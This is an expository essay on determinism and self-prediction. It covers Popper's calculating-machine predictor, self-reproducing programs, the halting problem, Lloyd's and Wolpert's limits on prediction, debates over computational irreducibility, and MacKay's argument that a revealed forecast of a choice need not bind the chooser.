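# Self-prediction and the open future of an agent in a deterministic world

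## Determinism, prediction and what an open future could mean

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. Human choices are events in the world, so if determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago already fixed what each person now alive will have for breakfast tomorrow. People still treat the outcome as open while they deliberate about breakfast. Philosophers have long asked whether this is a mistake, and since about 1950 part of the discussion has been about prediction. An ideal observer could in principle calculate a person's choice in advance. It is much less clear that anyone could settle the choice for her by telling her the result. The same puzzle arises for any embedded agent, meaning any agent, human or machine, that is a physical part of the world it represents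 and acts on.

### Determinism as a mapping of states

Write S(t) for the complete state of the world at time t. In a deterministic world the laws supply, for any time t₀ and any later time t₁, a function F such that

S(t₁) = F(S(t₀)).

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher of physics Ismael (2019) defines determinism as the claim that the future is a function of the present, so two different futures can never follow from the same present. David Lewis instead compared whole possible worlds. On his definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), determinism is true if any two worlds that obey our laws and match exactly at one time also match at every other time.

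The state has to be complete, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* shows. Mary notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The star's light entered the solar system only a day earlier, so the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix her decision. To fix it, a description of the world at that time would have to include everything within one light-month, and to fix the entire future, it would have to include all of space.

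The classic image of determinism comes from an 1814 essay on probability by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and could analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, and "the future as well as the past would be present to its eyes".

Determinism differs from fatalism, the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, a person's deliberation has earlier causes, but it still helps bring about the future. If she raises her hand because she chose to, then, other things being equal, her hand would have stayed down without that choice.

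Whether the actual world is deterministic remains unsettled. Even Newtonian mechanics may not be deterministic. John Norton described a frictionless dome shaped so that a ball at rest on top can stay there forever or start to slide at any moment in any direction, apparently without breaking Newton's laws. Many physicists take quantum mechanics to be a theory of chance, but its central equation is deterministic, and chance enters only through a further postulate about measurement. In 1952 David Bohm produced a fully deterministic version with the same observable consequences as the standard non-relativistic theory. The arguments about prediction mostly concern the sense in which the future could be open even if the world is deterministic, so they do not depend on whether it is.

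### Predictors outside the world and inside it

Determinism is a thesis about laws, while predictability concerns what someone can work out, and neither guarantees the other. Laplace's image makes the two easy to confuse, and Karl Popper even defined determinism in terms of predictability. On an ideal billiard table, without friction and with a rounded obstacle in the middle, the ball obeys deterministic laws. But each collision with the obstacle magnifies any small difference in the ball's starting direction, so a player who measures that direction with even the slightest error soon loses track of the ball. Conversely, physicists can predict the half-life of a radioactive element to many decimal places, even on interpretations of quantum mechanics that leave the decay of each atom to chance.

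An outside predictor is an idealised predictor outside the world it predicts. It knows S(t₀) and F and computes S(t₁), and its answer has no effects in the world. Determinism by itself guarantees that the answer is correct. An embedded predictor is part of the world and has to gather its information from within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports mathematical results according to which no embedded intelligence, finite or infinite, could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world remotely like ours.

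Even without such limits, an embedded predictor's prediction is an event with effects, and those effects may reach the thing it predicts. Often they are negligible, like the gravitational pull of an astronomer's computer on Jupiter. In human affairs they can be large. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win comfortably, so the candidate's supporters stay at home and the candidate loses. An outside predictor would have foreseen all of this. The pollster, with equally good information, could not have announced a defeat and counted on being right, because that announcement would have brought the supporters out. A revealed prediction is one that reaches the agent it is about before the agent acts. The definition of determinism does not guarantee that a correct revealed prediction is always available.

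Ismael uses the term "natural oracle" for a system embedded in the world that could predict everything in its own future, and denies that determinism implies one is possible. To do what Laplace described, his intelligence would have to be outside the world it predicts.

### Four senses of "open"

Philosophers mean several things when they call the future open. Four of them matter here.

| Sense | The future is open if | Does determinism rule it out? |
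|---|---|---|
| Nomic (from the Greek for "law") | the past and the laws are compatible with more than one future | Yes, by definition |
| Epistemic | the agent does not know which future is coming | No |
| Logical | before the agent chooses, there is no description of the choice that the agent would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve | Disputed |
| Deliberative | what happens depends on how the agent deliberates | No |

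The logical sense comes from Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist who wrote of the "logical indeterminacy" of a choice. The other three labels follow *Our Naïve Representation of Time and of the Open Future* (2023), a survey study of what people without training in philosophy believe about the future. The study explained nomic openness to participants by describing two universes in which a woman called Katie decides to have coffee with her breakfast. If everything ran again from the first moment, Katie might decide differently in one universe but would choose coffee every time in the other. The examples of the remaining senses will also use Katie's choice, with tea added as the alternative.

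In the universe where every rerun ends in coffee, Katie's choice is not nomically open. But she may still think about how badly she slept and how long a drive she has ahead of her, and these thoughts lead her to make coffee. If she had remembered her doctor's advice about caffeine, she would have made tea, so her choice is deliberatively open. In the other universe, suppose her drink depends on an undetermined event in her brain that her reasons don't affect. Her future is then nomically open, but her deliberation has no influence on it.

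Whether an agent knows what will happen is independent of whether her deliberation can affect it. If Katie has had coffee every morning for ten years, she may know that she will have it today, though she would still switch to tea if she saw a good reason. And she may not know whether there is milk in the fridge, which her deliberation doesn't affect. The physicist Roger Penrose made the general point in 1979 that what strikes us about the future is the feeling that we can affect it, which is separate from the difficulty of guessing it. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, concludes from Penrose's remark that an account in terms of ignorance alone leaves out what needs explaining. Price, in *The practical arrow*, agrees that acting differs from observing but thinks that Ismael should distinguish them more sharply. Price argues that explaining why we can affect the future and not the past also requires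 appealing to the agent's own orientation in time.

The milk example helps separate the logical sense from the epistemic one. An accurate report on the contents of the fridge is binding on Katie whether or not she has read it, because reading it changes nothing in the fridge. Now suppose a neighbour has calculated an accurate forecast of her drink from the state of her brain and sealed it in an envelope. While the envelope stays shut, Katie is merely ignorant. If she opens it, her brain is no longer in the state from which the neighbour started, and she may have coffee anyway or get annoyed and make tea. Information normally removes ignorance, but here it also affects the thing it is about. Ismael calls this interference, meaning that the fact represented depends on the act of representing it. This does not yet show that Katie is free to disbelieve every forecast, since the neighbour might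 find a self-consistent one, which stays true once its own effects are counted. MacKay and his critics disagreed about whether even that would bind her.

Another sense of openness in the literature is alethic openness, which means that statements about the future are not yet true or false. This sense matters little here. If determinism holds, there are already truths about everything Katie will do, but most philosophers agree that these truths alone don't take away any of her abilities. It is a fallacy to infer "she must have coffee" from "it is true that she will have coffee". Many lay people seem to hold a similar view. In the survey, 70% of participants sided with a character who said that her eating cereal tomorrow could exist "out there" in the future without the past and present having determined it.

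The same study found that 61% of participants thought our universe nomically open. It cites earlier surveys in which 66% judged the future alethically open and 87% judged it deliberatively open. These figures deserve some caution because they come from separate surveys, and because the study that produced the 61% figure excluded 732 of its 856 recruits, most of them for failing comprehension questions. Still, they give some reason to doubt that the ordinary idea of an open future is simply the denial of determinism.

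### Compatibilism and the consequence argument

Compatibilism is the view that free will could exist in a deterministic world. Incompatibilism is the view that free will is possible, but only where determinism is false. Neither view implies anything about whether our own world is deterministic. Many recent writers use the two words for claims about moral responsibility, which is a different question. Compatibilists typically hold that the future is open in the deliberative sense, because it depends on our choices, and our choices depend on reasons that we can examine and revise. Incompatibilists reply that a deterministic world still has only one possible future, however carefully we deliberate.

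The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* gives it in its simplest form. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail each of our acts. Neither the remote past nor the laws are up to us, so if determinism is true, our acts are not up to us either.

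Van Inwagen also gave a formal version of the argument. Let H describe the state of the whole world at some time before any agents existed, let L be the laws, and let P be any truth, for instance that Katie has coffee. Write □p for "p is logically necessary", and Np for "p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". The argument uses rule Alpha, which permits the step from □p to Np, and rule Beta, which permits the step from Np and N(p → q) to Nq.

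1. □((H and L) → P), from determinism
2. □(H → (L → P)), from 1 by logic
3. N(H → (L → P)), from 2 by Alpha
4. NH, because no one has a choice about the remote past
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta
6. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta

The Consequence Argument depends mostly on Beta, which is invalid as it stands. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta implies that if no one has a choice about either of two facts, no one has a choice about their conjunction. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin. No one had a choice about its not landing heads, because no one could have made sure that it landed heads, and the same is true of tails. But people did have a choice about its landing neither way, because someone could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the point and adopted a stricter operator, on which no one can do anything such that, if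 she did it, p *might* be false. This makes the argument valid, so the counterexample has not disposed of it, but the new version needs stronger premises. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* strengthens only one of the two premises.

Suppose that Katie has coffee in a deterministic world but was able to make tea instead. If she had made tea, either the past or the laws would have been different, which seems to give her an absurd power over one or the other. Lewis accepted the conditional but denied that it gives her any such power. On his theory of counterfactuals, if she had made tea, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, when events would have departed slightly from the actual laws. Her making tea would neither have been that departure nor have caused it. Other compatibilists question whether the past has a special standing. In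 most deterministic physical theories, later states fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones. Hoefer (2023), in *Notes to Causal Determinism*, observes that no physical theory's description of the world includes "the present", which is supposed to divide a settled past from an unsettled future.

Because "open" has so many senses, the two sides might simply mean different things by it. Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed that "can" means "compatible with the relevant facts", where context determines which facts are relevant. A native speaker of Estonian can speak Finnish in the sense that she could learn it quickly, but not in the sense that she could work as an interpreter tomorrow. Likewise, Katie can have tea given the contents of her kitchen, but not given the entire past and the laws of nature. Van Inwagen rejects this explanation of the dispute. He holds that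 both sides are talking about the ability people ordinarily take themselves to have when they deliberate, and that one side is wrong about it.

The seven steps of the consequence argument do not refer to a predictor or to anyone's knowledge, so it makes no difference to them whether Laplace's intelligence exists or whether Katie's envelope is open. Showing only that she cannot know her choice in advance therefore does not undermine the conclusion. Showing that no forecast is binding on her establishes something about what she ought to believe, but a further step is needed to draw a conclusion about what is up to her. Someone who appeals to self-prediction to answer the consequence argument directly must either give a reason to reject one of its premises or rules, or explain why the conclusion does not threaten the kind of openness that matters to someone choosing.

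## A calculating machine set to predict itself

Karl Popper thought that Laplace would have been wrong even if Newton's physics had been entirely true. In a two-part paper of 1950, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, he imagined a calculating machine in a classical world and argued that it could never predict all of its own future. He returned to the argument in *The Open Universe*, written in the 1950s and published in 1982. Ismael, whose later work has the same title, notes that Popper wanted to play down the novelty of quantum mechanics. If a classical world already contains events that nobody inside it can predict, quantum theory did not introduce unpredictability into physics.

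### Popper's predictor

Laplace's intelligence has unlimited knowledge, so no experiment could test whether it is possible. Popper replaced it with a machine he called a predictor. Baczyński (1999) describes this machine in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, a Polish study of the argument. It is a physical object that obeys the same laws as everything around it, measures a limited region with limited precision, and produces predictions. A prediction task specifies a mechanical system that is sufficiently isolated from outside influences, a quantity such as the speed of one of its particles, a future moment, and a degree of precision. Popper defined "scientific" determinism as the claim that for every such task, it is possible to build a predictor that carries it out.

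The definition in the book requires the prediction to come from within the system. It also includes what Popper called the principle of accountability, under which the predictor must be able to calculate in advance how precise its measurements have to be. Otherwise a determinist could excuse every failed prediction by saying afterwards that the measurements were too rough.

The 1950 definition allows different predictors for different tasks, so to refute it Popper needed a task at which every possible predictor fails. A machine that cannot predict itself does not provide such a task, because a second machine might predict the first.

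### The three arguments of 1950

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, count three arguments in Popper's paper. One is that a machine cannot keep a description up to date if the description must include the machine's own act of describing. Suppose it prints a record of everything that happens in its room. Printing an entry is also an event in the room, so it needs a further entry, and printing that entry needs another. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* falls behind in a similar way, taking a year to write up the first day of his life. Popper's own example was a man drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in. The plan always leaves out the stroke he is drawing at that moment.

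If a machine needs a separate entry for every event, a complete record of its own activity must also include the printing of each entry. If each entry takes as long to print as the event it reports, the backlog never shrinks. A faster machine might describe an hour's events in half an hour, that half hour in a quarter of an hour, and so on, for a total time of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or one hour. But if it works in discrete steps, it still has a last entry, whose printing goes unreported. A machine that behaves regularly can avoid this problem. If it prints "I print this sentence once a minute" every minute, those seven words describe all of its printing, past and future. Popper's argument therefore applies only to machines whose activity has no such pattern.

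Another argument is that a predictor cannot hold enough up-to-date information about itself. Suppose the machine's memory has m possible states and the rest of the machine has r, with r at least 2. The whole machine then has m × r possible states. The memory would need a different state to record each of these, but it has only m. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe*, rejected Laplace's argument on the similar ground that no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the necessary information.

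The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to predicting the machine's complete state. A prediction of whether the machine will print 0 or 1 at noon needs only one bit, and Popper's own tasks require only limited precision. The machine may also be able to store its design and starting state and calculate later states when it needs them, in which case it will run out of time before memory. Rummens and Cuypers set both arguments aside because these arguments depend on the predictor's limited capacities. They wanted a future event that no predictor inside the world could predict, however powerful.

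Popper based another argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose someone will ask the predictor tomorrow whether all the information it then holds is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the predictor cannot settle this from that information. Popper inferred that it cannot determine today whether it will be able to answer tomorrow, even though printing an answer is a physical event like any other.

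Rummens and Cuypers reply that nobody has to build a predictor that takes such questions. A better one would print an error message whenever it received a purely mathematical question, and it could easily predict that message. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

A questioner could try to get round the filter by building a second machine that searches the predictor's information for a contradiction and lights a lamp if it finds one. She could then ask whether the lamp will ever light, and because that question is about a lamp, it might pass the filter. But Popper's tasks always name a definite moment. Whether the lamp will be on at noon tomorrow depends on a finite number of steps in the search, and a fast enough computer can complete them all. Gödel's theorem concerns proofs of any length, so once there is a deadline, the predictor's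 problem is speed, and the theorem no longer gives us a task that defeats every predictor.

### Predictors that watch each other

Popper moved from a machine that cannot predict itself to an event that nobody in the world can predict by considering how predictors affect one another. Fink reconstructs this step in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. A predictor that cannot predict its own states cannot calculate how it will disturb other things. It can usually keep the disturbance negligible, but not when the other thing is a predictor studying it in turn, because a predictor has to amplify weak signals to measure anything. Only a machine outside this "society of predictors" could predict its members successfully.

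Fink is not persuaded, because Popper seems to imagine a series of provisional predictions, each accounting for the effects of the one before, so the series never ends. The predictor might instead look directly for a self-consistent prediction, one that already includes its own effects. In classical mechanics a disturbance is another interaction under the same deterministic laws, so nothing in principle prevents the predictor from calculating it. Fink suggests, as a fallible intuition, that a powerful enough algorithm could solve the resulting equations.

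This shows that having effects does not by itself make a prediction impossible, but it does not guarantee that a solution exists. Whether one does depends on how the predicted system responds, and there is none for a device that does the opposite of whatever prediction it is given. Rummens and Cuypers credit writers of the 1960s and 1970s, including MacKay, with building the argument on a case like this.

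### Predicting tomorrow's science

*The Open Universe* contains a further argument that does not depend on a calculating machine. If people could know today what science will have achieved in a thousand years, they would already have those achievements, which would then not belong to the future. Popper used "the growth of knowledge" to mean the acceptance of theories that people do not yet accept or have not yet thought of. If a scientist cannot predict what she will know tomorrow, she also cannot predict what she will do with that knowledge or how her surroundings will change as a result.

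The argument works best for a person's own discoveries, though even there it has exceptions. For example, a patient may know today that she will know tomorrow whether her test was positive. Other people's discoveries are often predictable, as when a teacher who already has a proof foresees which proof a student will find. To rule out every predictor, Popper has to consider discoveries that are new to everyone, and the argument then depends on everyone having incomplete theories. A machine that started with the true laws of a deterministic world would have no new fundamental theory to discover, only calculations to do, so against it Popper has to rely on the arguments about self-prediction.

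### What Popper thought he had refuted

Popper disputed the belief that science supports philosophical determinism, but he did not claim to have shown that a classical world has more than one possible future. Maynard Smith compares philosophical determinism to a cinema film whose later frames already exist, and reports that Popper did not think this view could ultimately be refuted. Popper also warned against attributing a theory's features to the world. Physicists can use Newton's theory to calculate later states from earlier ones, but in Popper's view this makes only the theory deterministic. A determinist can reply that if Newton's laws were the complete truth about how things move, and fixed every later state, the world would be deterministic too.

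Baczyński reports two objections to the definition. W. B. Gallie pointed out that after an event has happened, someone might still show that a full enough description of the earlier state entailed it. Being unable to finish the calculation in time does not affect whether the earlier state fixed the event. Popper accepted this and answered that he had attacked only the testable doctrine that people inside the world can improve their predictions as much as they like. Anthony O'Hear asked why a determinist should hold that doctrine. Popper's arguments concern knowledge about one's own knowledge, and a determinist can exclude such cases from what is predictable.

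O'Hear's objection seems right. Popper gave good reasons to doubt that a machine could keep a complete account of itself while it runs, but the openness they imply is epistemic, because an outside predictor could still calculate everything the machine will do.

### A program that contains its own source code

Popper's plan of the room suggests that a finite object cannot contain a complete description of itself. For computer programs this turned out to be false. The source code of a program is its full text, and a program can contain all of it. The trick also works in English:

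> Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces the instruction itself, complete with its quotation. The same words serve once as a command and once as material for the command to work on, so there is no need for a copy inside the copy. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

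```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly these two lines.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, makes the trick general. Let t be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some input w. Then there is a program R such that, for every w,

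R(w) = t(⟨R⟩, w),

where ⟨R⟩ is the source code of R. In other words, whatever a program can do with a text that someone hands to it, some program can do with its own text. To build R, a programmer writes it in two parts. Part A stores the text of part B. Part B reads that text and works out from it what part A must look like, since part A does nothing except store it. It then joins the two texts and applies t to the whole.

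The theorem shows that a machine can describe its own design without an infinite regress, but it doesn't show the same for the machine's state, which changes at every step while the source code stays fixed. Sometimes the design is enough for a correct self-prediction. A program that always reaches its last line, `return "tea"`, can look up that line, announce that it will return "tea", and then do so.

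### The halting problem

Other programs are harder to read. Suppose someone claims to have written `halts`, a program that examines any program and always answers correctly, after a finite time, whether it will ever stop. These five lines refute the claim:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
    return
```

The second line applies `halts` to `contrary` itself, which the recursion theorem allows. If the answer is that `contrary` stops, the third and fourth lines keep it running forever. If the answer is that it runs forever, `contrary` skips to the last line and stops. Either answer is false, so nobody can write `halts`. Alan Turing proved essentially this in 1936.

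The proof is a diagonal argument, which defeats any proposed general predictor by constructing a case that does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The name comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. Each cell shows what the program does with that input. A program that reverses every entry on the diagonal differs from the first program on the first input, from the second program on the second input, and so on, so it is not in the list.

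Others can predict what `contrary` does. Suppose a programmer installs an imperfect version of `halts`, which answers that `contrary` will run forever. Then `contrary` stops, and anyone who examines the two programs together can see that it will. A different prediction program may get this case right, but someone can then write a new `contrary` that this program gets wrong. The halting problem alone therefore does not refute "scientific" determinism, because it shows only that every predictor fails at some task, while Popper's 1950 definition called for a single task at which every predictor fails.

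A program can also fail to predict itself without being contrary. This one tries to find out what it will do and then do it:

```
def decide():
    prediction = simulate(decide)
    return prediction
```

Here `simulate` runs a program to the end and reports the result. To finish, it has to run a copy of `decide`, which starts by simulating another copy, so no copy ever reaches its last line. If the program finished after n steps, the simulation inside it would also have taken at least n steps, and the whole program more than n, which is impossible. Yet either "coffee" or "tea" would have been a correct prediction, because the program returns whatever it predicts. It never answers because it is written to run itself to the end first. A program that reasons about its source code without running it need not fall into this regress.

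### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies these results to people. A "decider" is anything that takes in the information it needs for a decision, processes it and gives the decision. Lloyd assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics, and that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can simulate those laws, if necessary with a source of random numbers or quantum hardware. Suppose the deciders are numbered, and d(k) is decider d's answer to the yes-or-no question k. A perfect predictor would compute a function f(d, k) that equals d(k) if d reaches a decision and "fail" if d deliberates forever. Such a predictor would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Any given prediction algorithm must fail some of the time, though better algorithms fail less often.

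Real decisions have deadlines, and Lloyd gives a second proof for them. Allow each decider T steps, where T depends on the length of the problem, and count silence as No. A program can now compute f, by running the decider until the time is up. The question is whether it can always do so within the same T steps. Suppose it can. Define a new decider g by

g(k) = NOT f(k, k).

Given the number k, g uses f to predict what decider k will answer to question k, and gives the opposite answer. If f meets the deadline, so does g, so g has a place in the list of deciders. When g receives its own number, g(g) = f(g, g) because f predicts correctly, but g(g) = NOT f(g, g) by the definition of g. This contradiction means that a general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. (The sketch ignores the few steps that g needs to copy its input.) Lloyd takes the method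 from a 1965 theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns.

The same reasoning applies to deciders that can simulate other deciders and themselves. Such a decider cannot answer every question about her own future behaviour, and if she must decide by a deadline, simulating her decisions takes longer than making them. Lloyd concludes that, whether or not the world is deterministic, people feel free because they cannot know what they will decide until they have worked through the decision.

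The "Turing test" of the title is a set of four questions for the decider to put to herself.

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that she has free will. A thermostat does not meet these criteria because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system seems to meet them if it is given extra memory when it needs it, since it allocates memory and processor time to its own operation as well as to everything else. He does not infer that it is conscious.

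The theorems are correct, but they prove less about Katie at breakfast than Lloyd's conclusion suggests. They show only that any method that has to work for every decider and every question sometimes fails or runs late. Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to predict people's decisions must spend "on average" at least as much effort as they do, but the proofs contain nothing about averages. One of his own anecdotes suggests otherwise. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant called Josie's, where he studied the menu for a long time, felt that anything was possible and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

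### Wolpert's inference devices

Lloyd's results depend on the assumption that a computer can simulate physics. Wolpert (2007) does not make this assumption in *Physical limits of inference*. He argues that devices that observe, predict or remember all share one mathematical structure, and proves limits on them that hold whatever the laws of physics are.

The central proof shows that no inference device can infer whether its own conclusion is no, however much information it has and however fast it works. An inference device has a setup, which includes the question someone has put to it, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. To infer whether some fact holds, it needs a setup for which, among all possible histories of the universe containing that setup, its conclusion is yes in exactly those where the fact holds. To infer whether its own conclusion is no, the device would therefore have to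 conclude yes in exactly those histories where it concludes no, which is impossible.

Wolpert's later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies the theorem to Laplace himself. Someone asks him whether, at a given later time, the universe will be in a state in which he is not thinking "yes" in answer to this question. If he is thinking "yes" at that time, the right answer is no, and if he is thinking "no", the right answer is yes. Laplace might construct a second demon to handle the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer to choose between them. But Laplace and all his demons together also form an inference device, so the theorem applies to them too.

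Wolpert also defines "strong" inference devices, the counterparts of universal Turing machines, which can simulate any other Turing machine. He proves that no universe can contain more than one of them, even a classical universe without chaos. Wolpert says that the results prove Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense". The question that Laplace cannot answer correctly is about his own answer to it. The theorem rules out a device inside the world that is right about everything, but it leaves open whether a device could always predict correctly what people will eat for breakfast.

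### Does the cost of predicting matter?

Stephen Wolfram had offered a different computational explanation of why people seem free. Astronomers can calculate the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut and can be predicted only by simulating all its details nearly perfectly. He suspected that human behaviour is of this kind. Fink doubts that deliberation is generally irreducible, and adds that a decision does not become less free when an observer gets better at predicting it. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that even if Wolfram was right about why the will appears free, it hardly follows that the will is free.

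Krumm and Müller (2021) share this concern in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* and support it with a thought experiment. John decides every morning what to make for breakfast. In a world where physics is deterministic and computable, scientists scan his apartment overnight, including his brain, and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates it. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show John a prediction. If it finishes afterwards, they can open the safe in front of him and show him a result that was still computed only from the previous night's scan. Krumm and Müller argue that John must be free in both cases or in neither, so his freedom cannot depend on the simulation's speed.

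They ask instead whether the computer had to represent John's thoughts of his wife to get the breakfast right. They say that a process has computational sourcehood if every successful simulation of it has to reproduce its relevant steps, however long that takes. John could then regard himself as the source of the omelette if he identifies himself with the pattern of his thoughts and feelings, because that pattern would also be present in the safe. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) makes the same distinction between sourcehood and mere irreducibility.

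Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes have computational sourcehood, but they have not proved it. Let U be a universal Turing machine, which takes a description p of a machine T and an input x, and produces the output T would give for x. A standard textbook version of U works through T's steps one at a time, and a simple rule recovers each state of T from the state of U. But not every universal machine does this for every T. Suppose T calculates an enormous prime number, discards it and prints nothing. A modified U can recognise this T and halt at once, giving the same empty output without simulating anything. There are infinitely many machines like T, since adding unused internal states to T gives a new one each time.

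A weaker conjecture is that every universal machine simulates infinitely many machines step by step. That could be true just because the simulated machines were all minor variants of one machine, so Krumm and Müller look for a version that covers a diverse range. They must also specify which rules count as reading T's state off from U. If any computable rule is allowed, a machine that merely copies its input counts as universal, because the rule itself can compute T's state from that input. In *Free Agency and Determinism*, the published version, Krumm and Müller (2023) conclude that the rule must preserve structure, and that simplicity or efficiency alone is not enough. They do not completely settle whether a satisfactory definition exists.

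Ismael also thinks, for another reason, that Lloyd is wrong to locate the obstacle in computing time. If Katie could simulate her decision about breakfast quickly and easily, she would know the result while she was still deciding, and she could act against it. Solving the halting problem would not change this. Ismael holds that the ability to defy any revealed prediction explains why people think they are free better than computational limits do, and also better captures the sense in which they are free.

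The diagonal proofs support Ismael's diagnosis more than Lloyd's presentation suggests. Both `contrary` and the decider g contain a prediction of their own behaviour and do the opposite. Faster hardware would not prevent this, and neither would a component that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs, since Turing showed in 1939 that machines with such a component have a halting problem of their own. Lloyd's argument about the amount of computation required fits `decide` better, because `decide` does not reverse any prediction and still never works out its own answer. But `decide` fails because of its method, and people have other methods. At Josie's, Lloyd could have predicted his lunch as easily as his wife did, by remembering his past orders, and he would still have had to order it.

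## MacKay's scientist who reads your brain and tells you your choice

Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch without telling him. Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who reads a person's entire brain, correctly works out her next choice, and tells her what it will be. MacKay thought that she would not be bound to believe the prediction, even in a fully deterministic world, and that this was enough to make her choice free.

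### A paradox at the Ratio Club

MacKay trained as a physicist, worked on radar during the Second World War and then taught at King's College London, where his interest moved from computers to the brain. From the late 1940s he belonged to the Ratio Club, a group of young researchers, including Alan Turing, who met at the National Hospital in London to talk about brains and machines. Coghill's *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (2023) quotes MacKay's recollection that he presented "a curious paradox" to the club, "I think in 1952".

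The paradox involved an imaginary instrument, the cerebroscope, which displays the activity of any part of a living brain. Suppose a woman points it at her own visual system. Seeing the picture changes the activity there, which changes the picture, and so on, like feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. Other people could see certain states of her visual system that she could never see herself. MacKay did not think this mattered much, because the instrument could print a description in words instead. He then imagined pointing it at the part of the brain that stores her beliefs. Believing the printed description would change the part of her brain it describes.

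Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, traces the first published version of MacKay's argument to the end of a 1954 paper. MacKay wrote there that nobody could allow for the effect of a prediction on him, because he would always be "one jump ahead of the data". Most critics discuss the version in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", published in *Mind* in 1960. MacKay developed the argument in a lecture, *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe* (1967), and defended it until his death in 1987. He credited the basic logical point to Popper's 1950 paper.

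In his 1960 paper, MacKay attacked what he called the stock argument against free will. According to this argument, if physical causes wholly determine my brain processes, and if someone could infer my decisions from those processes, then a fully informed observer could know my choice before I make it. My impression of freedom would then be an illusion due to my ignorance of the facts. Many defenders of free will rejected the first premise and hoped that quantum physics would leave room in the brain for the will to act. MacKay granted both premises for the sake of argument but denied that the conclusion followed.

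MacKay also thought that an undetermined event in the brain would be no help. As he explained in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, it might bring a new idea to mind, but it would make a person feel less in control of her decision. A close connection between her choice and the brain state just before it guarantees that the person who chooses is the one who weighed the pros and cons.

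### The argument in six steps

MacKay's example was a choice between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Suppose Katie makes this choice just after eight o'clock, in a deterministic world where a scientist can read her brain without disturbing it.

1. Everything Katie believes has a counterpart in the physical state of her brain, so her beliefs cannot change unless that state changes too.
2. At eight o'clock the scientist writes down a complete and accurate description of the part that stores her beliefs. Katie knows nothing about the description, so it describes a brain that does not believe it.
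3. If Katie believed the description, her brain would be in a different state and the description would be inaccurate.
4. She would therefore be wrong to believe it, although the scientist, who keeps it to himself, is right to.
5. From the description and the laws of nature, the scientist derives that Katie will choose porridge. If she believed this forecast, her brain would not be in the state from which he derived it.
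6. So before she chooses, the forecast has no unconditional claim to her assent either.

A forecast has an unconditional claim to someone's assent if she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. In a footnote to *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) gave the example of an eclipse. Anyone who accepts celestial mechanics and the astronomers' data has to accept the date they calculate. MacKay's thesis of logical indeterminacy is that no description of what a person will choose has this kind of claim to her assent before she chooses.

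The first step requires only that beliefs cannot change while the brain stays the same. It leaves open whether beliefs are anything more than brain states. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, compared a person to a ship signalling with a lamp. A physicist could describe every flash without mentioning the message, yet the message is not an extra event that the flashes cause, and it cannot change while the flashes stay the same. Someone who thinks beliefs can change without any change in the brain will reject step 1, but she will also reject the stock argument, which needs a similar assumption.

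Many forecasts about Katie do have a claim to her assent. Once a sneeze is far enough advanced, the scientist can tell her that it is coming and she cannot stop it. If news of her breathing rate would excite her and speed up her breathing, he can calculate the effect and give her a figure that will be correct once she has read it. MacKay called such actions involuntary. He called an action voluntary if it is physically determined but no forecast of it would stay valid if the agent were told it. He reserved "spontaneous" for physically undetermined actions. He thought voluntary actions include everything we call free and responsible.

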